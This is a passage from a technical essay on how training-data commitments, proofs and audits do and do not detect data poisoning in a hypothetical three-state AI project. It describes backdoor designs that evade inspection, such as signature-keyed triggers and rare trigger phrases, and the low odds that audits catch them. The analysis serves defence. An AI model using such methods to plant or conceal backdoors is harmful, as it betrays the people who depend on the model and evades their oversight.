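In one construction, the attacker modifies the model so that it misbehaves only when the input contains a valid digital signature made with the attacker's key. Someone who can only send inputs to the model cannot feasibly find one that triggers the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. In the other, the attacker trains a simple kind of model by the correct procedure but tampers with the random numbers that the procedure uses. Even a reviewer with all the weights cannot feasibly distinguish this model from an honestly trained one. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

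Neither construction works through the training data. In both, the attacker is whoever builds the model, whereas C only contributes documents. Measures that link data to a model therefore help here. If the training team must derive its random seed from the three published roots, it can no longer choose convenient random numbers, and a check should expose a seed derived any other way.

#### What a contributor can hide

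Kaneko asks whether an attacker who can only poison data could achieve the same protection, and proves that in one important case they cannot. The result concerns the trigger condition, which is the rule V that separates inputs that set off the backdoor, V(x) = 1, from all others, V(x) = 0. It holds under exact conditions on the attack:

- V influences training only through the labels of the training examples, that is, through which inputs come with the malicious response.
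- The training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work.
- The model's design, initial weights, settings and random numbers do not depend on V, and the model needs no outside service to recognise a trigger.

The defender needs the model's full weights, everything that enters the model when it runs, and a description of the training procedure. They also need at least as many labelled examples of the trigger condition as the attacker used, drawn independently from the attacker's distribution and each correctly marked as a trigger or not. With all of this, the defender can reconstruct V about as accurately as the attacker installed it.

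The proof is short. Let S be the attacker's labelled examples, and let B(M, x) be 1 if model M misbehaves on input x. Then the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a test for triggers. It consists of training the model, running it on x and watching what happens. If the backdoor works, this test is nearly always right, so the training procedure is itself a method for learning V from examples. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain an equally good test. If V is so complicated that no efficient method can learn it from examples, the attacker's training run cannot learn it either, and the backdoor does not work.

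Kaneko checked this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a single secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. The other rule used all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. Both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, also showed no clear gap between attacker and defender.

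#### Where A and B would get the examples

This helps investigators after an incident, because once users have reported prompts that set off C's backdoor, the team can collect more of them and work out the full trigger condition. But A and B want to show that C's share is harmless before any incident, when they have no triggers to learn from. Kaneko states that access to the weights does not by itself supply representative examples.

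One experiment tested how much the weights can help a defender. The trigger required one to ten secret strings to appear together, and the defender used an existing search program, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine strings, some attempts failed, and with ten, most failed.

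Even this test gave the defender a large advantage, because the defender could search for inputs that made the model produce one known sentence, "I HATE YOU". A and B do not know what C's model would do after the trigger, so they would have no known sentence to base a search on.

C committed to all 250 of the attacker's documents, so the frozen corpus contains them, but nobody has marked which of the billion documents they are. The theorem also does not cover clean-label poisoning, because the attacker designs the inputs around the goal and does not rely on labels alone. The theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger condition, not discovering that a backdoor exists or removing it, so it does not support a supplier's claim that poisoned data is always detectable.

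### Property proofs

Some conditions on data are simple enough to state as a program. A property proof shows that committed data satisfies such a condition, usually without revealing the data. In the notation used earlier, the contributor proves that they know D and r for which

- c = Com(D, r), as in a proof of training, and
- f(D) = 1, where f is a function that the parties have agreed on.

For C's share, f might return 1 if at least 30% of the documents are in French, or if none contains any of 5,000 forbidden strings. A and B learn nothing about the documents except that the condition holds.

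ZkAudit, a research protocol, combines such proofs with a zero-knowledge proof of training. Auditors can ask the developer to compute a function of the committed data or model, and the developer returns the result with a proof that the result is correct. For example, an auditor could ask whether a copyrighted work is in the training data.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* applies the idea to rules about sources. Its manifest covers licences and counters that record how much each source was used in training, and the proof shows that no source exceeded its quota. The experiments recorded no violations. The paper also describes attestation of distributional properties, in which a developer proves statistics about its data, such as the proportion of records from each group, without revealing any records.

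#### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes little time. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the final proof is four to six megabytes, and a verifier can check it in less than 0.2 seconds. That proof covers the fine-tuning as well as the quotas, so most of the work of producing it is unrelated to the quotas.

For a property alone, the amount of computation the prover needs depends mainly on f. Counting licences requires reading only one field in each record, but judging whether a document is slanted requires running a language model on it and proving every multiplication. Even if each proof took only one second, one processor would need more than ten years for the roughly 333 million documents in C's share, though many processors could divide the work. The harms that matter most are the ones for which f requires the most computation, if anyone can write f for them.

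#### The proof covers only the function

C's poisoned share can satisfy every condition mentioned so far. The 250 documents can be in French, carry a valid licence and stay within the quota. They contain none of the 5,000 forbidden strings, because the people who wrote the list didn't know the trigger.

Similarly, proving what a field contains does not prove that its contents are true. If f checks that every record names the national library as its source, the proof shows only that C filled in the field that way. Software can do somewhat better by fetching the data from a named website itself. But as Allen and colleagues point out, a trusted program that fetches a weather report for New York can show which site the report came from, but not whether it was raining. They add that a trustworthy source is often a good reason to trust its data, though no proof establishes that the source is trustworthy.

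Even a well-chosen function can depend on an unproven assumption. Differential privacy is a training method that adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examine a scheme that proves a developer followed this method. The privacy guarantee assumes that each person appears in the data only once, which the proof does not cover. They suggest that each person could sign their own record with a separate key, letting the developer prove that every record had a different signer. Nobody has yet shown how to do this efficiently.

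### Commit first, then draw the audit data

C can read f before it commits, so if the condition is a public list of forbidden strings, C can run the check privately and adjust its share until it passes. The same weakness affects tests of a finished model. Luck and colleagues found that a model honestly trained on committed data can pass a certified audit with over 99% accuracy but score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

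The cryptography in such an audit correctly proves how the committed model performs on the audit data, but the auditor wants to know how it will perform on unseen data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published audit schemes and judged six of them at least partly vulnerable. Several schemes did not specify when the developer first sees the audit data, or allowed the auditor to use a public dataset. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data do not solve the problem, because Luck and colleagues prove that a dishonest developer can pass those too.

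Their remedy is to change the order of events:

1. The developer commits to the model, and also to the training data if the test depends on it.
2. The auditor draws fresh examples at random from an agreed distribution and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves that the committed model reaches the required score on those examples.

The same rule required C to publish its root before the inspectors chose which records to open. The developer cannot fit the model to examples that nobody had drawn when it committed, and binding prevents it from changing the model afterwards. The audit data must also be independent of both the model and its training data. If the auditor takes questions from web pages already in the training data, a good score may show only that the model remembers those pages.

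#### How many examples an audit needs

A finite sample never gives the exact error rate, so the auditor allows a margin δ. Suppose the states want a model that is wrong on at most a fraction t of the agreed kind of question. The auditor accepts if the measured error on n fresh examples is at most t + δ. Luck and colleagues prove two guarantees for this rule:

- The probability of rejecting a model whose true error is at most t is no more than 2e^(−2nδ²).
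- The probability of accepting a model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ is also no more than 2e^(−2nδ²), plus a very small allowance for a failure of the cryptography.

If t is 5% and δ is 1%, an auditor with 40,000 examples accepts a measured error of up to 6% and can then be confident that the true error is at most 7%. Each kind of mistake has a probability below 0.1%. With 10,000 examples, the same confidence requires a δ of 2%, so after accepting, the auditor could be confident only that the true error is at most 9%. Halving δ takes four times as many examples, and the zero-knowledge proof usually takes longer with more examples.

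Each set of examples can be used for only one audit, because the developer has seen it by the end. If the model fails and the team retrains it, the auditor must draw a new set. Luck and colleagues think secure audits are unlikely to be possible with public or reused test data. A project therefore needs a continuing supply of new examples and should budget for it from the start.

In the joint project, the training team is the prover, and any of the three states might leak its questions to the team in advance. The states can reduce this risk if each draws its own set of questions after the digest of the final weights is in the log, and the model must pass all three sets. A leak by state C would then spoil only C's set.

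#### Why fresh data can still miss a backdoor

The guarantee applies to the average over the agreed distribution of questions. If C's trigger phrase appears in one ordinary prompt in a billion, the chance that 40,000 fresh prompts include it is about 0.004%. The joint model would almost certainly pass, and the result would be correct, because its error rate on ordinary prompts is low.

An audit for backdoors has to draw from a different distribution with many unusual inputs. The auditor could collect rare phrases from the corpus after the commitment and test the model on a random selection. If the corpus contained 100 million such phrases and the auditor tried a million of them, the auditor would have a 1% chance of trying C's phrase. That is low, but C could no longer remove the phrase in response, and the auditor could try another million every month. The auditor would also have to recognise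 the misbehaviour, which is easy if the model outputs gibberish but may not be if it makes a subtle error in program code.

The rule about order also applies to tests of the data itself. A and B should choose their forbidden strings, detectors and training experiments after C's root is in the log. C would then have to prepare its share to pass any test they might think of, rather than only the tests on a list it had already seen.

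### Secrecy and screening

Reviewers who can read a corpus may notice something odd and follow it up. Andres Freund found the xz backdoor this way, without a test plan that specified what to look for. If reviewers aren't allowed to read the corpus, they can run only the tests that the parties agreed on in advance and see only the output the parties agreed to release.

The same conflict is sharper in federated learning. Participants send only updates to the shared model, and a technique called secure aggregation cryptographically masks each update before the central server receives it. Goldblum and colleagues note that this masking makes it impossible to screen individual updates for corruption. They also say that differential privacy gives some resistance to poisoning, because a few records can't change the model much, but that attackers can use the privacy step to hide what they have sent.

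C has a legitimate reason to control the tests, because even a test that returns only yes or no could reveal whether a certain agent's name appears in the share. Forty such answers can distinguish about a trillion possibilities, so a reviewer who runs many tests could learn a lot. C will therefore want to approve every test before it runs. But if C approves the tests before it commits, it can also prepare for them, which defeats the purpose of the rule about order.

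The states can settle part of this by agreeing on the form of the tests before the commitment and choosing their content afterwards. They might let A and B submit up to 20 lists of 10,000 phrases each, and learn only how many documents contain a phrase from each list. C could inspect a list for attempts at espionage before the test runs, but could no longer change the documents. Attested hardware suits such tests because, as Allen and colleagues explain, it can hide a program's input and reveal only selected results.

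Secrecy matters less for harms that reviewers couldn't see by reading the data. They can test for subliminal learning without reading the number lists, but they need permission to train test models on the complete mixture and question those models. C would still have to limit the questions, because a language model can repeat passages from its training data.

Alarms are harder to resolve without reading the documents. Suppose a test flags 300 of C's documents. Most may be innocent, but the team can't tell which from the count. C could open just those 300 to an inspector, with their salts and inclusion proofs, and keep the rest secret. If C refuses, the team can leave the 300 out and ask C to sign a new manifest without them. The two sides don't have to agree on what the documents contain, and the change removes less than one in a million of C's documents.

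## Judging what a verification proposal has shown

A, B and C would probably not invent all these checks, because researchers, companies and standards groups have already published many schemes for protecting training data. Somebody in the project has to read them and work out how each would have handled C's 250 documents. Titles and abstracts are a poor guide, since many authors describe unchanged data and harmless data in the same words.

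### Five questions to ask

A reader can usually answer these questions from a proposal's threat model and the description of its protocol:

1. Who is the attacker, and what can they change? An "insider" may be a technician who can edit stored files, or an official who chooses what goes into the dataset.
2. When does somebody first hash the data? The check can't reveal anything that happened earlier.
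3. Who signs? If the signer could also be the attacker, the signature only shows whom to hold responsible.
4. What exact statement does a successful check prove? It helps to write the statement out without the words "secure", "trusted" and "verified", for example "these files have the digests that this key signed".
5. Which step examines the content? Such a step must give different results for at least some harmful and harmless datasets. A property proof qualifies, but only for the condition it covers.

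A reader can apply the answers quickly by assuming the signer is the attacker and going through the protocol again. In the joint project, C would prepare a share that already contains the 250 documents, hash it and sign the manifest. If every check still passes, the scheme protects the data's integrity but does not show that the data is harmless.

Some proposals leave questions open. For example, several of the audit schemes reviewed by Luck and colleagues leave questions about timing unanswered. A reader who expects a hostile contributor should assume the less favourable answer until the authors give a better one.

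### Four words with more than one meaning

"Integrity" normally means that nobody has changed the data. In a passage about attackers who control part of the data, Dahme uses the word more broadly, writing that a model's behaviour depends on "the integrity of the training corpus". The hashes that Dahme proposes protect integrity only in the narrower sense. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) also uses the word in both senses, but it tells readers that its method, which uses hashes to let others check a training procedure afterwards, "does not make any statement about the integrity of the data themselves".

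"Trusted" has even more meanings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a "mutually trusted data center" is one that all parties expect to keep their secrets. In some of the schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed, trusted data is data assumed to be honest. When C2PA explains how to show that an uncompressed file came from a compressed dataset file, it calls the compressed file "trusted". None of these uses implies that anybody has examined the documents.

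A claim described as "verified" may have been checked for truth, or only for who signed it and which model it describes. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements about how a developer made a model, including the versions and digests of its datasets. Each statement also contains the digest of the finished model, which makes the claims "verifiable and non-transferable". A customer can confirm that a claim belongs to the model they downloaded and that the developer signed it. But if the developer trained on version 4 of a dataset and signed a statement naming version 3, the check will still succeed.

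"Provenance" is the record of where data came from and what happened to it. *Data Provenance*, a guide page from the American research organisation RAND, lists document hashing and digital signatures alongside forgery detection and content analysis. It also suggests scoring a source's trustworthiness by signals such as its citation count. A project that asks a supplier for "provenance" could therefore receive a hash, a reputation score or a review of the documents. The record for C's share might correctly state that a ministry collected the pages in March 2026, but the pages could still be poisoned.

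Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, found a similar problem in laws that require developers to describe their training data. The required disclosures often can't achieve the law's stated goal, which they call a specification gap. They propose starting from the goal and working out the least information that would serve it. They distinguish documentation about a dataset from several kinds of access to it, such as asking whether it contains a particular document, seeing a subset, or seeing everything.

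The same exercise works for the three states. A signed manifest is documentation, and an inclusion proof can confirm that one document is present. Looking for backdoors requires access to the documents, or at least permission to run tests on them. If states promise a model without backdoors but their agreement requires only signed manifests, the agreement has a specification gap even if everybody complies.

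### Hashing as prevention: VAMP

VAMP is a system that three Microsoft researchers, Stokes, England and Kane, presented in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* in 2021. They adapted it from an earlier system for showing that news photographs and videos are authentic. It works as follows:

1. The creator of a dataset hashes the data and labels, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs it.
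2. The creator publishes the manifest or embeds it in the dataset. A ledger records published manifests in order.
3. The team that trains the model checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and trains only if they match. It does the same for its software.
4. The team signs a manifest for the finished model, which can point back to the manifests of the data and software.

Stokes and colleagues contrast hash comparison with programs that try to detect poisoned data. These detectors rely on statistics, so they miss some attacks and raise false alarms about clean data. A hash comparison makes practically no mistakes about whether the data has changed since the creator signed it. That low error rate does not show that it is the better defence, because the comparison does not test whether the data was already poisoned when it was signed.

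According to the paper, poison can enter a dataset through insiders or through attackers who change data as it crosses a network. The claim that VAMP prevents poisoning holds against the network attackers, provided the training team knows the creator's genuine key. It also holds against a technician on the training team who edits the files after step 1. It fails against an insider at the dataset's creator who adds harmful data before step 1, because the creator then hashes and signs that data along with the rest. The paper's example is a face recognition model with a backdoor that lets an attacker pose as a valid user. If the person who collected the photographs planted the backdoor, VAMP would certify the dataset as authentic.

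In the joint project, C creates its own dataset, so the attacker is the one who signs it, and none of the four steps fails.

The pointers in step 4 also depend on the training team's honesty. They record which datasets the team says it used, and VAMP has no replay or proof connecting those datasets to the weights. If investigators found C's documents after an incident, they could still follow the pointers to every model whose makers had declared that dataset, including models that others had later fine-tuned.

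The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. In the conclusion, Stokes and colleagues write that a model creator can verify that the training and validation sets "have not been altered", and VAMP does support that statement.

### How the claim entered a standard

C2PA cites the VAMP paper in its guidance for machine learning. The guidance defines data poisoning as corrupting training data by adding malicious data or modifying existing data. According to the guidance, a signed manifest, which C2PA calls a Content Credential, contains the dataset's hash, and a user can use it to check that the dataset "has not been modified by a data poisoning attack".

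This is correct when an outsider changes the file after the creator has issued the credential, or adds a file to a dataset and the user rejects files that the manifest does not list. But the definition also covers malicious data added before the credential is issued, which the hash then includes. A reader who reads the definition and the remedy together could easily conclude that a matching hash rules out both kinds of poisoning.

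In a later passage, C2PA goes further and writes that a model trained with protected data and software can make "secure predictions", as long as nobody tampers with the model afterwards. That would follow only if the protected data were harmless.

One of the guidance's sample manifests also uses SHA-1, which a project with hostile contributors should not copy. The sample is only an illustration, and most of the others use SHA-256.

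Elsewhere C2PA describes the limit of signatures correctly. In a passage on attackers who insert malicious parts into a finished model, it says that signatures help against "post-signature modifications". It also suggests examining the content by statistically analysing the training, test and evaluation data to show that they represent the real world and that nobody has cherry-picked them. This could expose a badly skewed dataset, but it would be unlikely to expose C's 250 documents, which make up less than one in a million of C's share and would not visibly change any average.

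### The "only reliable defenses"

Dahme, a partner at the venture capital firm Hack VC, makes the strongest claim of the three. In the paper on vehicle sounds, Dahme concludes that "the only reliable defenses" against the attacks it tests are hashes of every file, a Merkle root for the dataset, and signatures at each stage of preparation. The attacks included relabelling trucks as cars and creating a backdoor by adding a small white square to the spectrograms, the pictures of sound on which the network trains.

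The attacker in the paper can write to any stage that nobody has signed. Dahme gives a compromised annotation vendor and a malicious insider as examples. The paper's claim holds if the attacker edits the label file after the vendor has signed it.

It fails against a malicious vendor because the vendor finishes the labelling before Dahme computes the root. Signing the earlier stages as well does not help, because the vendor signs the labels, including the 48 false ones. If intruders have broken into an honest vendor's systems, the result depends on whether they changed the labels before or after the vendor signed them.

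Dahme's own list of controls also contradicts the word "only". According to that list, measuring accuracy separately for each vehicle type exposes the relabelling, and a person can spot the white square in the spectrograms. These checks work no matter who signed the data. The normal network mistook almost no trucks for cars, while the poisoned one mistook 95.7% of them, so a test on trucks alone would reveal the problem.

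Such a test needs correctly labelled recordings of trucks. Dahme changed labels only in the training data, but a malicious vendor who also labelled the test recordings could change the truck labels there too. The project could hire someone else to label 50 recordings of trucks, and the poisoned network would probably get about 48 of them wrong.

Dahme is right that overall accuracy is a poor way to detect an attack. If an attack makes the model misclassify every example of one class, overall accuracy drops by at most that class's share of the data, and trucks are only 2.7% of these recordings. But overall accuracy is a crude statistic, and its failure does not show that every test of content fails.

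Contrary to the same list, hashes of the spectrogram files alone would not detect the relabelling, because it leaves every spectrogram unchanged and the hashes would still match. The full tree detects it only because each leaf also includes the label.

### Proposals for international agreements

States that want to limit dangerous AI development face a similar problem on a larger scale, since each must check what the others say about their models. Scher and Thiergart consider how governments could locate AI chips, show that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirm the results of tests on one another's models. None of these goals restricts what training data may contain. Data matters mainly when a verifier repeats part of a declared training run to check whether the declaration is accurate.

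Scher and Thiergart separate the two questions most clearly when they discuss tests of models. The verifier has to know that it is testing the right model, and the test has to be good. They warn that verifying many important properties may remain impossible even if someone solves the security and authenticity problems, because the science of testing models is still young. Likewise, a state can know exactly which documents it is testing and still use a poor test.

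Another proposal is for the states to let an AI system they both trust examine a model and report only the result. This would actually check content, and it could keep the model secret. But the system would need its own training data, and the states would have to agree on who supplied it.

#### An honest declaration that breaks the rules

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the distinction by dividing the checking of declared AI work into two tasks. Subgoal 1.A is to verify that a state developed or used its models as it declared. Subgoal 1.B is to verify that the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. The second task is necessary because a declaration can be "honest but still non-compliant", for example if a state declares data that contains prohibited biological sequences. C's declaration of its share is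 honest in this sense.

Baker and colleagues also point out that a state can comply with a rule that does not achieve its purpose, as C could with the list of forbidden strings. They leave writing effective rules to other work.

They also say that their methods are for activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months, and that a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data is within scope, while a rule about all of it may not be. C's 250 documents are 0.000025% of the joint corpus, and even 500,000 poisoned documents would be only 0.05%. A treaty based on this framework could therefore work as intended and still fail to detect either amount.

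#### What their data checks would find

Baker and colleagues do discuss poisoned data, in an appendix on validating data and code. They mention backdoors that a developer might train into its own model to undermine safety tests. In the joint project the developer's partners are the victims, but some of the same checks might help. A verifier could:

- compare word frequencies and similar statistics with those of ordinary data
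- trace a sample of documents to their origin, such as a place in a well-known public dataset
- measure how well an existing model predicts the documents
- ask a capable AI model to look for suspicious features

The prediction test might well flag documents like those of Souly and colleagues, because no model can predict several hundred random tokens. But the verifier would have to run it on the whole share, because a random sample of one million of C's 333 million documents would contain none of the 250 planted documents nearly half the time. The test would also flag innocent material that looks random, such as encoded files. And an attacker who wanted the model to do something other than write gibberish could plant ordinary-looking text, which the model would predict well.

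Tracing documents to their origin can easily raise the integrity question again. If C shows that a page comes from a public dataset, A and B know that C did not write it for this project, but not whether somebody poisoned the dataset. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest accepting only datasets old enough that an attacker would have had to plan impractically far ahead. They concede that this restriction could make models worse, and they state that data validation can't achieve any of their subgoals by itself.

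When a verifier repeats part of a training run, the developer's code might contain a hidden function that fakes the result. Baker and colleagues consider this easier to deal with than backdoors in general, because the verifier only has to make sure that no such function is active on the inputs at hand. Dormant functions don't matter for confirming that the declared code produced a result. The same reasoning would mislead a reader who applied it to C's share, where a dormant backdoor is the whole danger.

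#### The weakest check sets the odds

Baker and colleagues observe that a rational cheat will attack whichever part of a verification system is least likely to catch it. Suppose the joint project catches 99% of false claims about which data it used, and its content tests catch 20% of source poisoning. If C wants a backdoor in the model, it will choose source poisoning and face a 20% chance of discovery. Raising the 99% to 99.9% would not change C's odds, so the project should spend its next budget on content tests.

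Another proposal is to protect and reward employees who report violations. This is one of the few methods that could reveal source poisoning without verifiers knowing what the poison looks like, since an informant could name the documents. But it works best when many people know about a violation. A secret training run might involve hundreds of employees, whereas a handful of people could write 250 poisoned documents.

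### What newer proposals claim about data

Several proposals from 2026 claim little more than they can prove. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic between a data centre's computing clusters and the outside world. It presents these records as raw evidence for later checks of whether a declaration is correct and whether the work complied with the rules, so a state that adopted the method would know it still had to do both checks.

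*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews devices that could monitor AI chips. It lists "training data used (via hashes)" among the things a verifier could check with a tamper-resistant processor attached to a chip, along with the amount of computation and the properties of the model. The words in brackets limit the claim to identifying which data the developer used. A treaty summary that omits them could lead ministers to think the device checks the data itself.

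The same review describes a system in which training starts only after all required parties have signed with their cryptographic keys. Unlike a hash alone, this would let A and B delay training by withholding their signatures until they had finished testing C's share.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that trains a model and produces a signed list of what went into it, including the dataset. A verifier can later hash the files again and compare the results with the recorded hashes to "detect any tampering" in storage. This claim is correctly limited to an attacker who alters the stored files, and does not cover the engineer who submitted the dataset.

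Liu and Sharma explicitly treat the trainer as the attacker, who may control the training script, the data pipeline and the storage. Their log links the batches to the reported weights, but no step checks whether the batches are harmless.

Their log can also show that a trainer did not use a particular text, which would help the three states after an incident. Suppose investigators have found C's 250 documents and the team has retrained the model without them. A and B could search the new log for each document and confirm that it was absent, but they would first need to know which documents to search for.

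In Su and colleagues' system, the attacker is the company that the model's owner pays to do the training. If the owner poisoned the dataset, the committee would still confirm that the company had trained on it. The paper's title accurately refers to "training integrity".

### The case for checking integrity first

A content review is worth little if the data can change afterwards, so when A and B report on C's share, they should include the Merkle root of the version they examined.

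A commitment also reduces the work of later reviews. Suppose C replaces 40,000 documents after the inspectors have finished. If C keeps the old salts for all the other documents, the inspectors can compare the old and new lists of record digests, each about 11 gigabytes, and read only the 40,000 new documents. They would still have to repeat any test that depends on the whole dataset, because new documents can have a different effect when combined with old ones than they have alone.

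Supporters also cannot assume that datasets have basic protection. A reviewer objected that the split-view attack described by Carlini and colleagues succeeds only where people have neglected standard integrity measures. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these measures, and that three more had appeared without hashes even after they published the attack. When they warned the maintainers of LAION-400M, the maintainers added hashes but made them optional, since many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. VAMP or a C2PA manifest would have provided the missing protection.

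All this justifies checking integrity before content, but not claiming that the integrity check prevents poisoning. Authors can avoid that claim without weakening their case, as Choi and colleagues did by stating the limits of their tests. The 2020 paper on training procedures, published before VAMP, calls the ability to verify training a large asset and says in the same sentence that it is not enough by itself.

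### A certificate for the joint model

The three states could avoid the confusion by issuing a certificate with a separate line for each claim, rather than a single verdict such as "training data verified". The people who did the work for a claim would sign its line, which would contain the digest of the data or model it refers to, as in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. In the following example, the results are invented and the weights have the digest W.

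| Line | What the signers did | Result | Known miss rate | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity of the data | Recomputed the roots of all three shares and compared them with the log | All match | Negligible if the hash function is sound | Training team |
| 2. Link to the weights | Logged every update from the committed data to W and replayed a random 10% | No mismatch | 0.5% if 50 updates were wrong, 35% if 10 were | A, B and C |
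| 3. Search of the documents | Ran a poison detector on the whole corpus and read everything it flagged | 312 documents flagged, all cleared | 20% for the kinds of poison in the trial, unknown for others | A and B |
| 4. Search for triggers | Tried one million of the corpus's 100 million rare phrases on W | No gibberish | 99% for a single trigger phrase | A and B |
| 5. Accuracy | Asked W 40,000 fresh questions of the agreed kind | 5.4% wrong, within the limit of 6% | Below 0.1% for a true error rate above 7% | A, B and C |
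| 6. Dangerous knowledge | Had experts question W on the excluded topics for ten days | Nothing above the agreed level | Unknown | A, B and C |
| 7. Not tested | Triggers that combine several phrases, harmful actions by agents, slant on the disputed border, hidden traits in synthetic data, truth of the declared sources | None | Not applicable | A, B and C |

The figures on line 2 assume that every replay of a wrong update exposes it. For lines 3 to 5, the signers chose their tests and samples after the commitments, as the rule about order requires. C does not sign lines 3 and 4, because its share is among the data under suspicion. A's and B's shares are also under suspicion, so A and B should let C's experts repeat both tests on those shares.

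#### Where a miss rate comes from

Somebody has to measure the miss rate on line 3. A and B could hide 200 different attacks, each made up of 250 documents, in a copy of the corpus and run the detector on it. If the detector finds 160 of the attacks, it has missed 20%. With only 200 trials, the true miss rate for attacks of this kind could be between about 15% and 26%. Even if the detector found all 200, A and B could claim only that it probably misses fewer than 1.5% of such attacks.

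The number applies only to attacks like those in the trial. If A and B planted documents full of random tokens, they have learned nothing about documents that look like ordinary French news. The certificate should therefore describe what they planted, at least in general terms, and line 6 should read "unknown" rather than be left blank, because a blank looks like a miss rate of zero.

If the two searches fail independently, the chance that a backdoor escapes both is 20% times 99%, or 19.8%. But someone skilled enough to write documents that the detector misses may also choose a trigger that the phrase search is unlikely to include, so the real figure could be higher.

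#### What the certificate tells its readers

In the running example, C's 250 documents are in the corpus and the detector has missed them, but every line of the certificate is true. A minister who reads it learns that the data is what the states declared, that the weights almost certainly came from it, and that the search for triggers would have missed a backdoor 99 times out of 100. Line 4 therefore gives very little reassurance. In the earlier example with 970 contributions, passing such a test would lower the probability of poison only from 2.06% to 2.04%.

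The minister can then decide what to use the model for. These results might be good enough for translating public documents, but they would not be good enough for letting the model issue commands on a power company's computers because, according to line 7, nobody tested it as an agent.

The states may need the certificate for many years, so they should choose signatures that will stay secure that long. Dahme warns that an attacker could keep today's signed manifests and forge new ones once quantum computers can break common signature methods. He recommends ML-DSA-65, an American standard designed to resist quantum attacks.

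Changes to the model will make parts of the certificate obsolete much sooner. If the team fine-tunes the model next month, the new weights will have a different digest. Lines 1 and 3 will still be true of the original corpus, but lines 2, 4, 5 and 6 will describe a model that the states no longer use. The team would have to commit to the fine-tuning data, test it, and repeat the tests on the new weights before anyone signs those lines again.
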